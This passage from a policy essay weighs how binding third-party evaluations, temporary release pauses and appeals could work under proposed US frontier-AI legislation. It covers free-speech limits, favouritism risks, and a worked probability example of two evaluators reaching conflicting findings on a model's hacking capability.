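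Evaluators would also be under more pressure if their findings were binding. A tester who writes "we are worried about this model" in an advisory report may hesitate if the same words would cost a client hundreds of millions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors the opposite incentive, because an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. Auditors might then issue too many warnings, but that is a smaller problem if each warning leads only to a short delay.

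Anthropic's proposed limits on the agency would make lenient findings more dangerous. If the developer's report and the evaluator's review both played down a risk, the agency could not act on its own view that the model was dangerous. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases, which should help. Congress could also let the agency act on a government institute's finding.

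### Delay, and models out of reach

Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says defenders need advanced models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers. That is a good reason to keep any delay short, but defenders can get access without a public release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply to particular groups of users, so hospitals' security teams could use a model to fix their software while the public waited. Voluntary testing has also delayed models, as with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June.

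A harder objection to answer is that an American veto would not stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. If a comparable model is already free to download, blocking an American one prevents little harm, and the regulator should need stronger evidence to do it. But if the blocked model is much more capable than the others, even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare.

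Public weights are a reason to give evaluators' findings more force before release. Khan points out that developers can't observe incidents once the weights are out, so incident-reporting rules achieve little. A duty to answer findings would be almost useless if the developer answered after thousands of people had copied the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly covers open-source releases. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated models, including foreign ones, but that wouldn't affect private buyers or criminals.

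### Favouritism

Officials with a veto over model releases could use it to punish a developer they dislike. Transformer reports that observers partly attributed the removal in April of CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export order like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if officials issued it substantially because of such a risk. But they could give a different reason, such as the Pentagon's claim that it didn't trust the supplier. The commerce secretary, a political appointee, would have to consult the department's senior AI security official but could ignore the advice.

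An agency might also show favouritism through leniency, by stopping one company's model and ignoring an equally bad finding about a friend's. Courts would rarely help, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standard. A pause that began automatically after a finding of risk would be harder to apply selectively, because no official would have to start it.

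Weaker rules would still leave room for political interference. Officials could delay or edit a finding that a developer had to answer, and they could favour friendly auditors when granting licences. Officials have also put pressure on developers even when they had no formal power to block a release.

### Is a release permit a restriction on speech?

A developer might challenge a permit requirement as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. American courts seldom allow these. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but export rules required a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion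 with too little court review.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that decision to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its rules and the larger panel never ruled, so *Bernstein* isn't binding. Its reasoning also applies only partly to AI models. A developer's training code resembles Bernstein's program, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn an idea. A company that sells access to a model isn't publishing its code or its weights.

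The developer could argue instead that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept this argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a boy who died after using a chatbot. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. People who use AI to express their own message have a stronger claim to protection. In October 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on deceptive election content after the maker of an AI-assisted parody of Kamala Harris sued.

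Even if a model's answers are speech, the government may restrict them for reasons unrelated to their message. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it burdened speech, but upheld the law on national security grounds. A rule against models that break into networks would be fairly easy to defend this way, because it concerns what a model does. Judges might be stricter with a rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen, which is closer to a restriction on information.

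The procedure matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short time limit, a prompt court decision, and a censor who must go to court and prove the case. Anthropic's October draft fits this well because officials would have to ask a judge. The FRONTIER Act fits less well because courts could not review a temporary order until a final one replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional.

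Requiring developers to respond to evaluators' findings avoids prior restraint but compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring developers to publish test results would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one requiring them to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, since that explanation is partly an opinion.

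### A short pause and a quick appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would normally get a decision within another 30. It could see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

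This structure is sensible but has two weaknesses. If the department had published test methods, the secretary would have to apply them before a final order, but a secretary who wanted more discretion could avoid publishing any. The department would also hear the appeal against its own order.

A finding of risk should start a pause automatically, and an outside technical panel should review it quickly. Only an evaluator assigned by the agency should be able to start the pause, because otherwise a company could hire an evaluator to hold up a rival. The agency should be able to lift the pause at any time, partly to avoid giving private evaluators too much public power.

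A regulator with two evaluators also has to decide whether one positive finding is enough. Suppose both tests have the error rates from the earlier worked example and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, the two possible rules have these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either evaluator finds danger | 19 of 20 | 186 of 980 |
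| Stop only if both find danger | 13 of 20 | 10 of 980 |

One positive finding should be enough to pause a release for three weeks but not to ban it for long, because blocking models on a single finding would stop nearly ten safe models for every dangerous one. A longer order should require the panel to confirm the finding.

A null finding should neither clear a model automatically nor cancel another evaluator's positive finding. It should also lapse when the model changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have seven days to report that an earlier reassuring assessment was no longer valid.

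### Two evaluators, a week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 March 2027, and the agency has assigned two evaluators, Alder and Birch. On 8 March, Alder reports that the model shut down a simulated hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts, despite active defenders. Birch ran the model 20 times with its own software, and the model failed every time.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because either luck or Birch's software could explain the difference. If the two tests were equally hard and the four successes fell at random among the 40 attempts, all four would belong to the same evaluator about 11 per cent of the time.

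The agency can't simply let the two findings cancel out, because the answer depends on how good Birch's test is. With the error rates from the worked example, Alder's finding alone would raise the probability of danger to 14 per cent. Birch's null finding then lowers it by an amount that depends on how many dangerous models its test catches:

| Share of dangerous models that Birch's test catches | Probability that this model is dangerous |
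|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 11.3% |

A regulator that thought releasing a dangerous model was 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one would stop the release if the probability of danger was above 4.8 per cent. It should therefore allow the launch if Birch's test was as good as Alder's, and stop it if Birch's test was much weaker.

Under a voluntary scheme, the developer could launch on 15 March and cite Birch. Under OpenAI's proposal, it could launch the same day if it published the findings and its response. If Alder were the developer's auditor under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's written reply would not be due until 22 March, a week after the launch. Alder could prompt action before the launch only if it judged the danger both imminent and catastrophic. It would then have to tell the commerce secretary by 11 March, leaving the secretary four days to act.

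With an automatic pause, Alder's report would delay the model's release until 29 March at the latest. The panel would have to find out whether Alder's four successes were real, and could start by reading the logs of those attempts and rerunning them. It wouldn't need to decide which evaluator was more competent. If the panel found on 18 March that Alder had accidentally left a password in the model's files, the agency could lift the pause that day, and the developer would have lost three days.

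If the successes were real, they would still point to a risk despite Birch's failures. An attacker who succeeds in one attempt out of five has a 67 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The agency would then have until 29 March to decide whether the risk was acceptable. It might limit the first release to hospitals' security teams, or require a new safeguard and ask both evaluators to attack it. Any order should expire after 90 days unless new tests supported renewing it.

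If the panel couldn't tell by 29 March, the agency should be able to extend the pause once, for another three weeks, by naming the test it still needed. After that, the developer should be free to launch unless the agency could justify a longer order, because repeated extensions would let the agency block the launch indefinitely without proving its case.

The developer could also have avoided most of this by submitting the model earlier. If Alder had reported four weeks before the launch, a three-week pause would have ended before launch day, so a false alarm would not have delayed the release.
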